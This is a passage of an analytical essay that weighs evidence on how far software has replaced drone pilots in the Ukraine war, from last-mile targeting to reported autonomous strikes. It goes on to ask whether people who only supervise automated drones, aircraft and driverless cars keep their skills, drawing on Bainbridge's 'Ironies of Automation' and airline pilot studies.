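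No other evidence about drones comes from fighting on the scale of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. But most of the results come from people who make or buy the drones and have little reason to publicise failures.

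The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision, software that finds and follows objects in a camera picture, as a response to jamming, because drones that lost their pilot's signal were missing their targets. Both armies also keep pilots connected by flying drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. Ukrinform's *Ukraine tests next-generation bomber drones with longer range, secure communication* reports a trial in which bombers from 18 teams had to fly 20 km under electronic attack, hit targets and return. The trial emphasised a secure connection, so Ukraine's army evidently still values its pilots, at least on drones it hopes to reuse.

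Besides jamming, a shortage of manpower gives Ukraine a reason to automate. Russia has about three times the manpower, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, and developers hope software will free pilots' attention so that, for instance, one operator can direct several bombers. The officials CSIS interviewed wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat altogether.

### Who does each part of a mission

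Many of the drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Soldiers call them FPVs, for "first-person view". Most carry an explosive and attack by crashing into the target. Software has taken over some parts of their missions much faster than others.

| Stage | Usual arrangement in late 2026 | Where software does more |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | A crew prepares and launches the drone | Some reusable drones take off and land by themselves |
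| Navigation | The pilot flies by radio or fibre | Some long-range drones find their way without a pilot or satellite positioning |
| Search | People study video from drones | Software marks possible targets on the screen |
| Choice of target | A person decides | One reported test in 2024, and several claims that are hard to interpret |
| Final approach | The pilot flies, or locks the software on to the target and lets go | Guidance software is spreading quickly |
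| Assessment | People look at video, often from another drone | Software helps to sort the footage |

The table generalises from scattered reports, and practice varies between units. The pattern matches Cummings's advice fairly well. Software handles motion control and, increasingly, navigation, while people control the mission loop.

Search is less clear-cut, because software can already detect targets from further away than a pilot can in some conditions. CSIS reports that the software's recognition range has grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a user delighted that the software marks a target a kilometre away before the person has seen it, though the person still has to decide what to do about the target.

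Reports of "unmanned" operations can mislead readers about how much the software decides. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that unmanned does not mean autonomous. CSIS found that people had steered the machines remotely in a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024.

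### Last-mile targeting

The best-developed replacement for a pilot is *last-mile targeting*, software that keeps a drone on its pilot's chosen target after the link is lost. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drone dozens of military units use. The pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can guide the drone for about the last 500 metres.

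Simple versions follow a patch of pixels in the camera image. They can lose a vehicle when it drives through a shadow, because the pixels change. The Fourth Law's version recognises the kind of object it is following, so it can keep following it through shadows and gaps in a line of trees. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that the share of one brigade's drones reaching their targets had risen from 20% to 80%.

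He was selling the product and called the results preliminary. Neither the number of flights nor the conditions are public. CSIS gives similar figures, from 10–20% without autonomous navigation to 70–80% with it, but its interviewees included manufacturers, so this may not be independent confirmation. The CSIS paper describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20% but not 10%. It also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success, a looser standard than hitting a particular point on a tank.

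CSIS adds that units can now use one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. If each drone hits independently with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, which is between five and ten at the old hit rates and fewer than two at the new ones. The drone counts are consistent with the hit rates, but both may be the same estimate in different forms.

The rise from 20% to 80%, even if real, does not mean that software aims four times as well as a pilot, because the gain could come from avoiding jamming. In an invented example, if the link survived the final approach on only a quarter of flights, and the pilot then hit the target 80% of the time, the overall hit rate would be 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. Software that aimed exactly as well as the pilot but needed no link would hit 80% of the time. However, CSIS attributes the old failures to unskilled operators as well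 as to jamming, so the software probably outperforms some pilots. A fair comparison would need pilots' hit rates on flights where the link held.

### The 2026 trial and the tenfold increase

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the most informative public test, a September 2026 trial that the ministry ran with Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster. Seven manufacturers' drones had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. To pass, a manufacturer had to hit the vehicle in two of up to three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

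All seven faced the same task, which makes this better evidence than a company's own demonstration. But three attempts are too few to measure reliability. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time, and one that hits half the time passes half the time. In its account, the ministry doesn't mention jamming, decoys or bystanders.

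The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of the year and the trial. This is a count of hits, which could rise tenfold just because units received ten times as many guided drones, and there is no public baseline. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's production. If guided hits started at 0.5% of all hits, a tenfold rise with no change in the total would bring them to around 5%. The increase shows that units are adopting the software, which is some evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't show that the software has replaced most pilots on the final approach.

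### When the software loses its target

In 2023, Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area before diving on a target. Early versions reportedly had trouble locking on or staying locked. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate, so it is hard to say whether later systems fixed the problem. Even a steady lock doesn't mean the drone has the right target, because the software can hold perfectly to a decoy or to the wrong vehicle in a row of three.

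The Kyiv Independent watched a more ambitious system in a training field in western Ukraine. A reconnaissance drone costing about a million dollars photographed a parked car and the landscape on the way to it. A cheap attack drone, the D4, then had to use its own camera to follow those pictures to the car. Soon after launch, light rain blurred the camera, and the D4 strayed off course for about 20 minutes while the operators left the controls alone. It eventually got back on course and swooped over the car a few times.

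Both sides of the argument could cite this flight. The software met a problem that an experienced pilot might have handled by climbing, slowing down or coming home, and it recovered without a pilot. But it had 20 minutes to recover, over a training field where nobody was shooting at it. In combat, the battery might have run out or the target might have driven away. A single flight cannot show how often the D4 recovers, or whether it recovered this time because its software dealt with the blur or because the rain eased. Light rain is also not a novel condition in western Ukraine, and CSIS lists sensor trouble in bad weather among the reasons the military has automated in small steps.

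If such systems become reliable, they could extend last-mile targeting from 500 metres to 100 km or more. A person would still choose the target, but long before the drone arrived. If the target were a car, its passengers might change in that time, and no pilot would be there to notice.

### Interceptors and clear skies

Automation has advanced furthest in drones that intercept other drones. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range attack drones that fly to their targets by themselves, and Ukraine sends small interceptors to ram them or blow them up. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports a 2026 combat trial in the Kharkiv region in which an interceptor destroyed a Shahed after a single click by its operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, said the system had automated 95% of the engagement, from launch to the Shahed's destruction.

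It is unclear what the 95% measures. If it is a share of the steps or of the time, the remaining 5% may include the only step that requires judgement. But that judgement is much simpler in the air than on the ground. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to airliners since 2022, and a Shahed carries no people, so the main danger is hitting a friendly drone or dropping wreckage on a house. In effect, Ukraine is using operating limits as proposed in the third view, by giving software a job in which few cases need a person's understanding.

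The pilot's bodily skills matter less in the air, too. The usual argument for automating interceptors, as the Kyiv Independent gives it, is that Shaheds have begun to manoeuvre and that software can respond without waiting for a radio signal. Software can also allow for things the "operator cannot feel", such as gusts.

### Has full autonomy arrived?

In October 2025 the Kyiv Independent judged that full autonomy was "well out of reach" and would probably remain so. Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, expected AI to support people in the near future rather than replace them. One obstacle was the small onboard computer, which also limits delivery drones. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone software company Sine Engineering, said Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years without producing a car people could be sure of.

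Only part of the prediction has held up. Chulyk's comparison with cars was already weak, given Waymo's record, though Waymo's cars have far more room for computers than drones do. The same article reported that most Ukrainian interceptors lacked AI, but the Kharkiv trial has made that out of date. The point about hardware still applies. In October 2026 Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones' software was very different from the AI in data centres. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*, published in September, describes software that navigates, recognises targets and corrects its route under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

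Some reports suggest that drones had been choosing their own targets for some time before that. The best-known report concerns a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, which became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their links, searched for targets and attacked without any human decision. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

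The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The town was heavily contested, so artillery or another drone could have killed them. It is also unclear how well the ten drones chose targets compared with pilots. In the same report, a Ukrainian commander says his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

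"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Software that attacks anything it finds in a given area does not have to tell one person from another, because the planners decided before launch that everyone there was an enemy. This kind of full autonomy requires little of the pilot's expertise and was apparently within reach in 2024. A drone that could avoid attacking the wrong person would be a far greater achievement, and the reports contain no evidence that anyone has built one.

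Other claims are harder to classify because "autonomous" can refer to almost any function. In 2025 Fedorov said that small drones released from a larger "mother drone" up to 300 km away "autonomously identify and destroy targets", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered 'mother drone' for first time*. The system's maker said it could fly and attack without constant operator control, and could land and wait for a target, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes*. But if planners have picked an airfield and the software looks for aircraft there, people have still made most of the choice. The Kyiv Independent thought there was no chance that Ukraine would soon let long-range drones select their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities.

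In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainski drony iz ShI vzhe sami obyraiut tsili* ("Ukrainian drones with AI already choose targets themselves"), the aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap concedes that giving AI authority over force would be impractical in peacetime, but defends the technology in war because it works when jamming cuts off the operator. His argument is about what an army needs, and it doesn't establish whether the software chooses targets well.

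Ukraine officially says that a person decides on every strike. According to Small Wars Journal, the country also prohibits AI during the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with a defence ministry that tests AI guidance for this stage and boasts of a tenfold rise in its use. The rule that people choose the target is easier to believe, but jamming makes it hard to check because a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log.

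On this evidence, the 2025 judgement still holds for choosing targets on the ground, while interceptors have come close to full automation. In both cases, technical limits are only part of the reason humans are still involved. Azhnyuk said in 2025 that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible, and that the hard part was deploying it at scale. That would require trusting the software with thousands of decisions nobody could see.

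### What pilots add

Defenders of pilots sometimes say that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill and adaptability. The figure seems to be a rule of thumb, and no count of missions appears to support it. It could mean that skilled pilots succeed on 80% of flights, that 80% of failures are the pilot's fault, or that most of the difference between good and bad units comes from their pilots. Azhnyuk's 80% is a different figure, the hit rate when software handles the final approach.

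To estimate how much experience helps, a study would need to compare new and experienced pilots flying the same drones against similar targets on the same stretch of front. Their overall hit rates would be misleading, because commanders may give the best pilots the hardest targets or the best equipment. Making the comparison with and without last-mile targeting would show how much of the experienced pilots' advantage the software removed.

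Training times are rough evidence that machines can acquire expertise. CSIS reports that soldiers once needed extensive flying practice, but can now learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day. Steering a fast quadcopter into a moving vehicle is largely a bodily skill, and if a beginner can do it with the right module, the beginner no longer needs that skill. This fits Cummings's prediction that skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate.

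The same soldier still has to recognise a target worth attacking and bring the drone within reach of it. Soldiers can learn which button locks the software on in half an hour, but they need longer to learn what a stretch of front normally looks like, so that they notice when a burnt-out truck has moved since yesterday.

Knowledge of the enemy's habits can be partly codified. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data*, describes a model that uses records of earlier attacks and the weather to predict which types of drone will attack, in which areas and in which time windows. Its developers have tested it on real data, and it is ready to be connected to the army's systems. An experienced operator may make similar predictions without being able to explain them, and a model can draw on more attacks than any one person has seen.

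But habits change, particularly when the other side has started to exploit them. Nobody moves a crane over a warehouse yard because a drone has learned where it is, but if a forecast helps Ukraine stop attacks at dawn, Russian crews have a reason to attack at noon. Forecasts based on the old records will then be wrong. CSIS describes the same problem with recognising vehicles. Software can identify some decoys and camouflaged vehicles that fool the human eye, but the enemy keeps improving its decoys and camouflage, so the models need constant new data. Pilots can be slow to adapt too, but a pilot who has just fallen for a decoy may warn the next crew within minutes, with no need to retrain a model.

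### What combat footage teaches

The recognition software and its frequent updates depend on video from the front. People label the objects in the footage, and a neural network learns from the labels before it runs on a small chip aboard the drone. Unlike in most imitation learning, the software learns what a tank looks like rather than how a pilot moved the stick.

CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies preferred small models and small datasets, partly because small models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. Companies collected footage from their own operations or social media, and the military let some of them train models on selected data in a protected environment. The collections have since grown. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone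 footage. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Ukraine giving British companies access to battlefield data through the Avengers AI Labs programme.

Although there is a lot of footage, Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said a model trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

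Some gaps in the video would remain even with perfect cameras. If crews record the video on the ground, the recording stops when jamming cuts the link, so it misses the part of the flight in which software would have to take over. Video from an attack drone also ends at the impact, so another drone has to film the result. If the second drone finds a body, viewers may not be able to tell who the person was. The label "soldier" in the training data may then mean only that somebody believed the person was a soldier at the time.

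The video also leaves out what the pilot knew from other sources. He may have heard over the radio that a Ukrainian patrol was late coming back, so he let two men cross a field. The footage, like an ordinary flight log, would show only that the drone did nothing. Engineers could record the radio messages and pair them with the video, at some expense.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

How much recognition errors matter depends heavily on who is in the area. If software classified 95% of soldiers and 95% of civilians correctly, then in a village with 50 soldiers and 950 civilians it would label about 48 of each as soldiers, so half the people it labeled as soldiers would be civilians. Along a trench line with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, it would label about 940 soldiers and, on average, fewer than one civilian as soldiers.

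The same software could therefore look precise in a test at the front and perform appallingly in a town. A commander who confines it to the trench line is relying on a limit on where it operates instead of judgement about individuals, and that limit fails if a family is still living in a cellar nearby. The same arithmetic applies to a tired pilot with a blurred picture, who has an advantage over the software only if he can find out more by waiting, looking from another side or asking someone who knows the street.

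Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, draws on his own mistake to argue for keeping that decision with people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave the order to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded.

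The story is an odd defence of human judgement, since a human with good information and an elite unit got it wrong. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor reports and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision: "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. In his view, weapons that choose their own targets may work in the open ocean or high in the air, where there is little to cause errors. On a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which.

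His distinction between targets in the sky and targets in the street agrees with what has happened in Ukraine, where interceptors are the most automated weapons. The claim that software can never judge is less convincing, because large models already interpret scenes in ways that resemble the inference he describes. His own error does not support the claim either, since every report he had supported the same conclusion, and another person or a good machine with the same reports might well have fired too. The incident is better evidence for adding a check whose mistakes differ from the commander's, and in 2009 software could have provided that check.

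Ramos also remembers telling his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility. No drone can take responsibility, however well it recognises a child. But taking responsibility does not require a pilot's skill, or even a pilot. An officer who sends ten drones to attack whatever they find has also made a decision, though he made it earlier and knew less about who would be there.

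## Do people who only supervise keep the expertise?

A common compromise between keeping pilots and removing them is to let software fly the drone while a person supervises and takes over in emergencies. This works only if the person can still do what a practised operator could after months or years of mostly watching. Psychologists doubted that people could do this long before delivery drones existed.

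### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the problem using examples from chemical plants and similar industries. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. The operators then mainly watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. They usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but they have had less practice than operators used to get.

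Bainbridge gives the example of moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own corrections. A drone operator who takes over in gusts could easily face the same confusion.

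She expected understanding to fade as well, because people build it by trying things and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Good automation gives them little to try. It can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If one of a drone's motors is weakening, the autopilot drives it harder, and the flight looks normal on the screen until the motor has no thrust in reserve.

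Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on knowing they could take over. She based her argument on other people's studies, though, and most chemical plants give their operators more time than a drone does. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument on pilots.

### What airline pilots forget

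For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. At different stages, the researchers took away the autopilot, the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, the navigation computer, and the system that warns of failed instruments. A copilot carried out the pilot's requests but volunteered nothing.

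| Task without the usual automation | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments missed |
| Keeping to the assigned speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 missed, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots failed |
| Locating the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 were at least two nautical miles out |
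| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 failed |
| Checking a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 did not |
| Flying with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 triggered the stall warning |

The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills, although their speed control got much worse in one of the hand-flown conditions during the busy climb away from the runway. Their thinking was less reliable, and only one pilot completed the whole navigation exercise without making any of the errors the researchers were counting.

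All 16 pilots remarked on the faulty altimeter and the false airspeed, and 15 on the faulty heading. The problems came afterwards, when they had to compare instruments, work out which to believe and keep flying safely in the meantime. Half of them set off the stall warning four or more times before resolving the airspeed problem, and one did so 13 times. The crew of Air France 447 had faced a similar airspeed failure.

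A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, found the same pattern after four months without flying. People kept their hand-eye skills if they had learned them well, but they got significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of position.

People who only supervise retain their skill at motion control, which software already does better, while their skill at diagnosis fades. This is a problem for the compromise, because diagnosis is the reason for keeping a person. In Rasmussen's terms, the skill-based level survives disuse better than the reasoning above it, so the most tacit part of a pilot's knowledge may also be the most durable.

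Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without guidance. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Perhaps they had lost the habit of navigating because they had stopped following the flight, but with 16 people it is equally possible that easily distracted pilots were always worse at navigating.

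No one tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the results show that their reasoning was weak without it, but not that it had declined. Three of the 16 did not recall much early training with puzzling instrument readings and may never have had that skill.

Hand flying can also decline with disuse. *Flying the Needles* (2016) concludes from a larger test, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, that automation does erode fine control. The concern was with long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and leave most of the flying to the autopilot. Both studies could be right, since Casner and colleagues counted speed errors only above 10 knots and height errors only above 300 feet. A pilot could lose much of their finesse before crossing those thresholds, and Bainbridge had predicted that fine timing would deteriorate first.

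### Noticing and taking over

Bainbridge thought it impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. She relied on experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. In the best known, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed more of these long jumps after the first half-hour but still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong. But the long jumps came every few minutes, and a drone supervisor, who may wait months for an emergency, will probably do worse.

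Alarms can help when operators stop paying attention, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

After noticing an alarm, a supervisor still has to understand what is happening. Operators of manually controlled plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who answers an alert about one drone among twenty has not had that time to get a feel for what the drone is doing.

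Bainbridge argued that the choice between a person and a machine depends largely on how much time there is to respond. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If that response can't be reliably automated and failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. Between these extremes, a person may be able to gain time with a response practised until it needs no thought.

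The same drone can fall into any of these categories, depending on how its makers design the handover. If a supervisor needs 18 seconds to read an alert, understand the situation and send a command, a drone cruising at 30 metres per second travels 540 metres in that time, while one that hovers before sending the alert uses only some battery charge.

### One person and many aircraft

Giving a supervisor more drones should reduce boredom, up to a point. If each drone flies for *N* minutes between requests for help and each request takes *I* minutes, one person can in principle look after

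(*N* + *I*)/*I*

drones. With a one-minute request after every 29 minutes of flight, that is 30 drones.

The formula assumes that only one drone needs attention at a time. With only 15 drones, half the theoretical maximum, and requests at random times, the chance that at least one other drone needs attention when a request arrives is still 38% (1 − (29/30)¹⁴). A storm is worse because it affects all the drones. If all 15 need attention at once and each takes a minute, the last one waits 14 minutes, which may be longer than its battery lasts.

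Cummings warns that people monitoring many drones can become overwhelmed in a crisis and bored when nothing happens, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*. Armed forces have met both problems. A company therefore cannot choose a safe number of drones per supervisor from the average workload alone. It also needs to know how often many drones will need help at once, and what the drones will do while they wait.

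No one seems to have published a test, like the one on airline pilots, of how well people who supervise delivery drones keep their skills. Driverless cars are the nearest working comparison.

### The people who help driverless cars

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote assistants, the people who send guidance to a vehicle when its software cannot reliably choose what to do. Aurora (2026) replied that its assistants can send suggestions to a truck but cannot drive it. Most of the others described similar arrangements, though Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

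| Company | Who the assistants are | How they train |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Licensed drivers, about half in the United States and half in the Philippines | A test for each type of request, replays of recorded events, and retraining every six months |
| Aurora | Licensed drivers, including some who used to operate its trucks | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice |
| Motional | Staff at a centre in Las Vegas | About 60 days, including work on a closed course |
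| May Mobility | People with experience of remote operations, preferably with a relevant degree | Simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles |
| Tesla | Preferably people who have worked in ride-hailing or other in-vehicle jobs | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases |

Nearly all robotaxi supervisors can drive, and many presumably drive to work, so they keep up their knowledge of roads even if they never steer a robotaxi. A drone supervisor who has never flown has no such experience to draw on, so good results from driverless cars would not transfer directly to drones.

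Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The assistants do not watch the cars. According to the company's reply to Markey, when a car sends a request, an assistant certified for that kind of problem usually answers within seconds, then waits for a request from another car. In most cases the car has resolved the question by itself before the answer arrives.

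This arrangement largely avoids the vigilance problem, since nobody has to watch a screen on which nothing happens. But the car's software has to detect that it needs help. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes the three Waymo cars that entered the freeway construction closure in November, but it is unclear whether any of them requested advice. If the software has classified a closed lane as open, nothing prompts a request, and under Waymo's system no assistant would be watching.

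Assistants can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Axios reported another case in which an assistant told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but the school-bus case shows that they don't always do so.

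Cummings, who studied military drone crews by sitting beside them in their trailers, sees driverless-car companies repeating the armed forces' early mistakes. These include delayed video, confusing controls, uneven workload and poor planning for lost contact. The military changed how it trained drone operators once it understood what they needed to know. Cummings also complained that no regulations covered the qualifications of remote staff. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced standards for their licensing and training in April.

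Her concern about contingency planning also has some support. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated the software. If one in ten cars in a fleet of 3,000 sent a help request at the same moment, about 70 people would receive 300 requests.

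All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step in, so outsiders cannot judge how much practice the assistants get. Motional did disclose that in 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions were to help a car round an unusual stationary obstacle. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the software had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional also says that routes its assistants have reviewed can become training data for the software. The assistants may therefore be training the software to do the most common part of their job, which would leave them with the cases that nobody has managed to automate, as Bainbridge predicted.

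Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless vehicles, thinks the industry is evading the issue by distinguishing remote assistants from drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that the car and its assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together. That is a sensible test for drones too, but a good combined safety record would not show how much the assistants' expertise contributed to it.

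### When the last pilots leave

In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Some companies may now be relying on such skills in the same way. Aurora has retrained former vehicle operators as assistants, and a drone company that stops flying by hand will probably make its pilots supervisors.

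If a fifth of those supervisors leave each year and people who have never flown replace them, about a third of the staff will be former pilots after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and about a tenth after ten. A safety test in the first year would mostly measure former pilots, so a company could not assume from it that the arrangement would stay safe. Emergencies are rare, so several years might pass before the accident record showed any difference.

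The former pilots could write down what they know before they leave, but written instructions are often not enough. Collins found in the 1970s that no laboratory he studied had built a new kind of laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Newcomers pick up such knowledge by working next to someone who has it, trying things and being corrected. They can't learn this way from the former pilots once people stop flying the drones.

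The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to whole countries in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American bomb designers, who used large computer programs to predict how a weapon would explode. The programs simplified the physics, so designers had to judge when to trust a prediction. They learned this over years, from older colleagues and by comparing predictions with real tests.

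The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing also stopped for long enough, the last people with this judgement would retire and die, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work. They argued that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in that limited sense. They pointed out that later nuclear powers did not find it easy to build the bomb, even with a lot of information about the American design. Britain had sent scientists to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos but still took about five years to build its own bomb, longer than the original project. Tacit knowledge is only one possible reason, because post-war Britain also had far less money and industrial capacity to spare.

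The comparison with drones is closer than it looks, because a drone supervisor also has to judge when to believe a computer. He learns to do this by predicting how a flight will go and checking whether he was right. But flying a drone is cheap and legal, and hobbyists, racers and soldiers will keep doing it whatever delivery companies decide, so society is in no danger of forgetting how. A company could still lose local knowledge, such as how one model behaves with wet sensors downwind of a warehouse, and hiring an expert pilot from outside would not restore it.

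The loss could also spread to people who never supervise a flight. Engineers ask experienced operators which emergencies to simulate, and trainers learn from them which mistakes beginners make. Once everyone in the company has learned from the same simulator, there may be nobody left who can tell where the simulator is wrong.

### Simulators, hand flying and recorded cases

The simplest remedy is to let supervisors fly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that seemed absurd, practice in a simulator. The evidence that occasional hand flying works is weak. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. Recent practice made no significant difference to how well the pilots flew the arrival and the approach, though a study this small could easily have missed an effect.

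Hand flying may also exercise the wrong skill. Most of those 11 pilots kept the guidance display on and followed its instructions, so they practised manual control while the computer determined how the aircraft should fly. None of the 16 ever practised navigating without the computer. A drone supervisor who spends ten minutes a week with a joystick might likewise get better at steering but not at working out why two sensors disagree. The practice would also put an aircraft at risk, and armed forces have lost many aircraft in manual landings.

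Simulators are better suited to diagnosis. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that even computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of an industrial plant, but that teaching fast reactions required an accurate, expensive one. Since software handles most of a drone's fast reactions, its supervisors could probably train on the cheaper kind.

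Although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, a trainer can use faults that the trainee does not know about. The trainee then practises working out what is wrong rather than carrying out a memorised response. Training often fails to provide this kind of practice. In the 747 study, pilots whose airlines sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instruments coped no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the practice may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, more hours of the same training would not help much.

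Recorded cases come closest to the experience that Klein's fire commanders drew on. Waymo trains its assistants on playbacks of real events. May Mobility looks for sessions that an assistant could have handled better, turns them into simulations and reviews them with that assistant. This seems a promising way to pass on experience, because everyone can practise on an unusual case that only one person encountered. Neither company has published results that show whether it works. Waymo scores assistants on speed as well as correctness, which could discourage them from taking the second look that an unusual case needs.

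Casner and colleagues also considered asking pilots to monitor more actively, for instance by working out the next step before the computer displays it. They were unsure that people can do this reliably with a system that seldom fails.

### Whether supervising is an expertise of its own

Supporters of supervision can reply that all this measures people against a job that no longer exists, and that few people worry about car drivers being unable to handle a horse. Supervisors may develop other skills, such as judging which of twenty drones needs attention or recognising when a particular version of the software is likely to go wrong.

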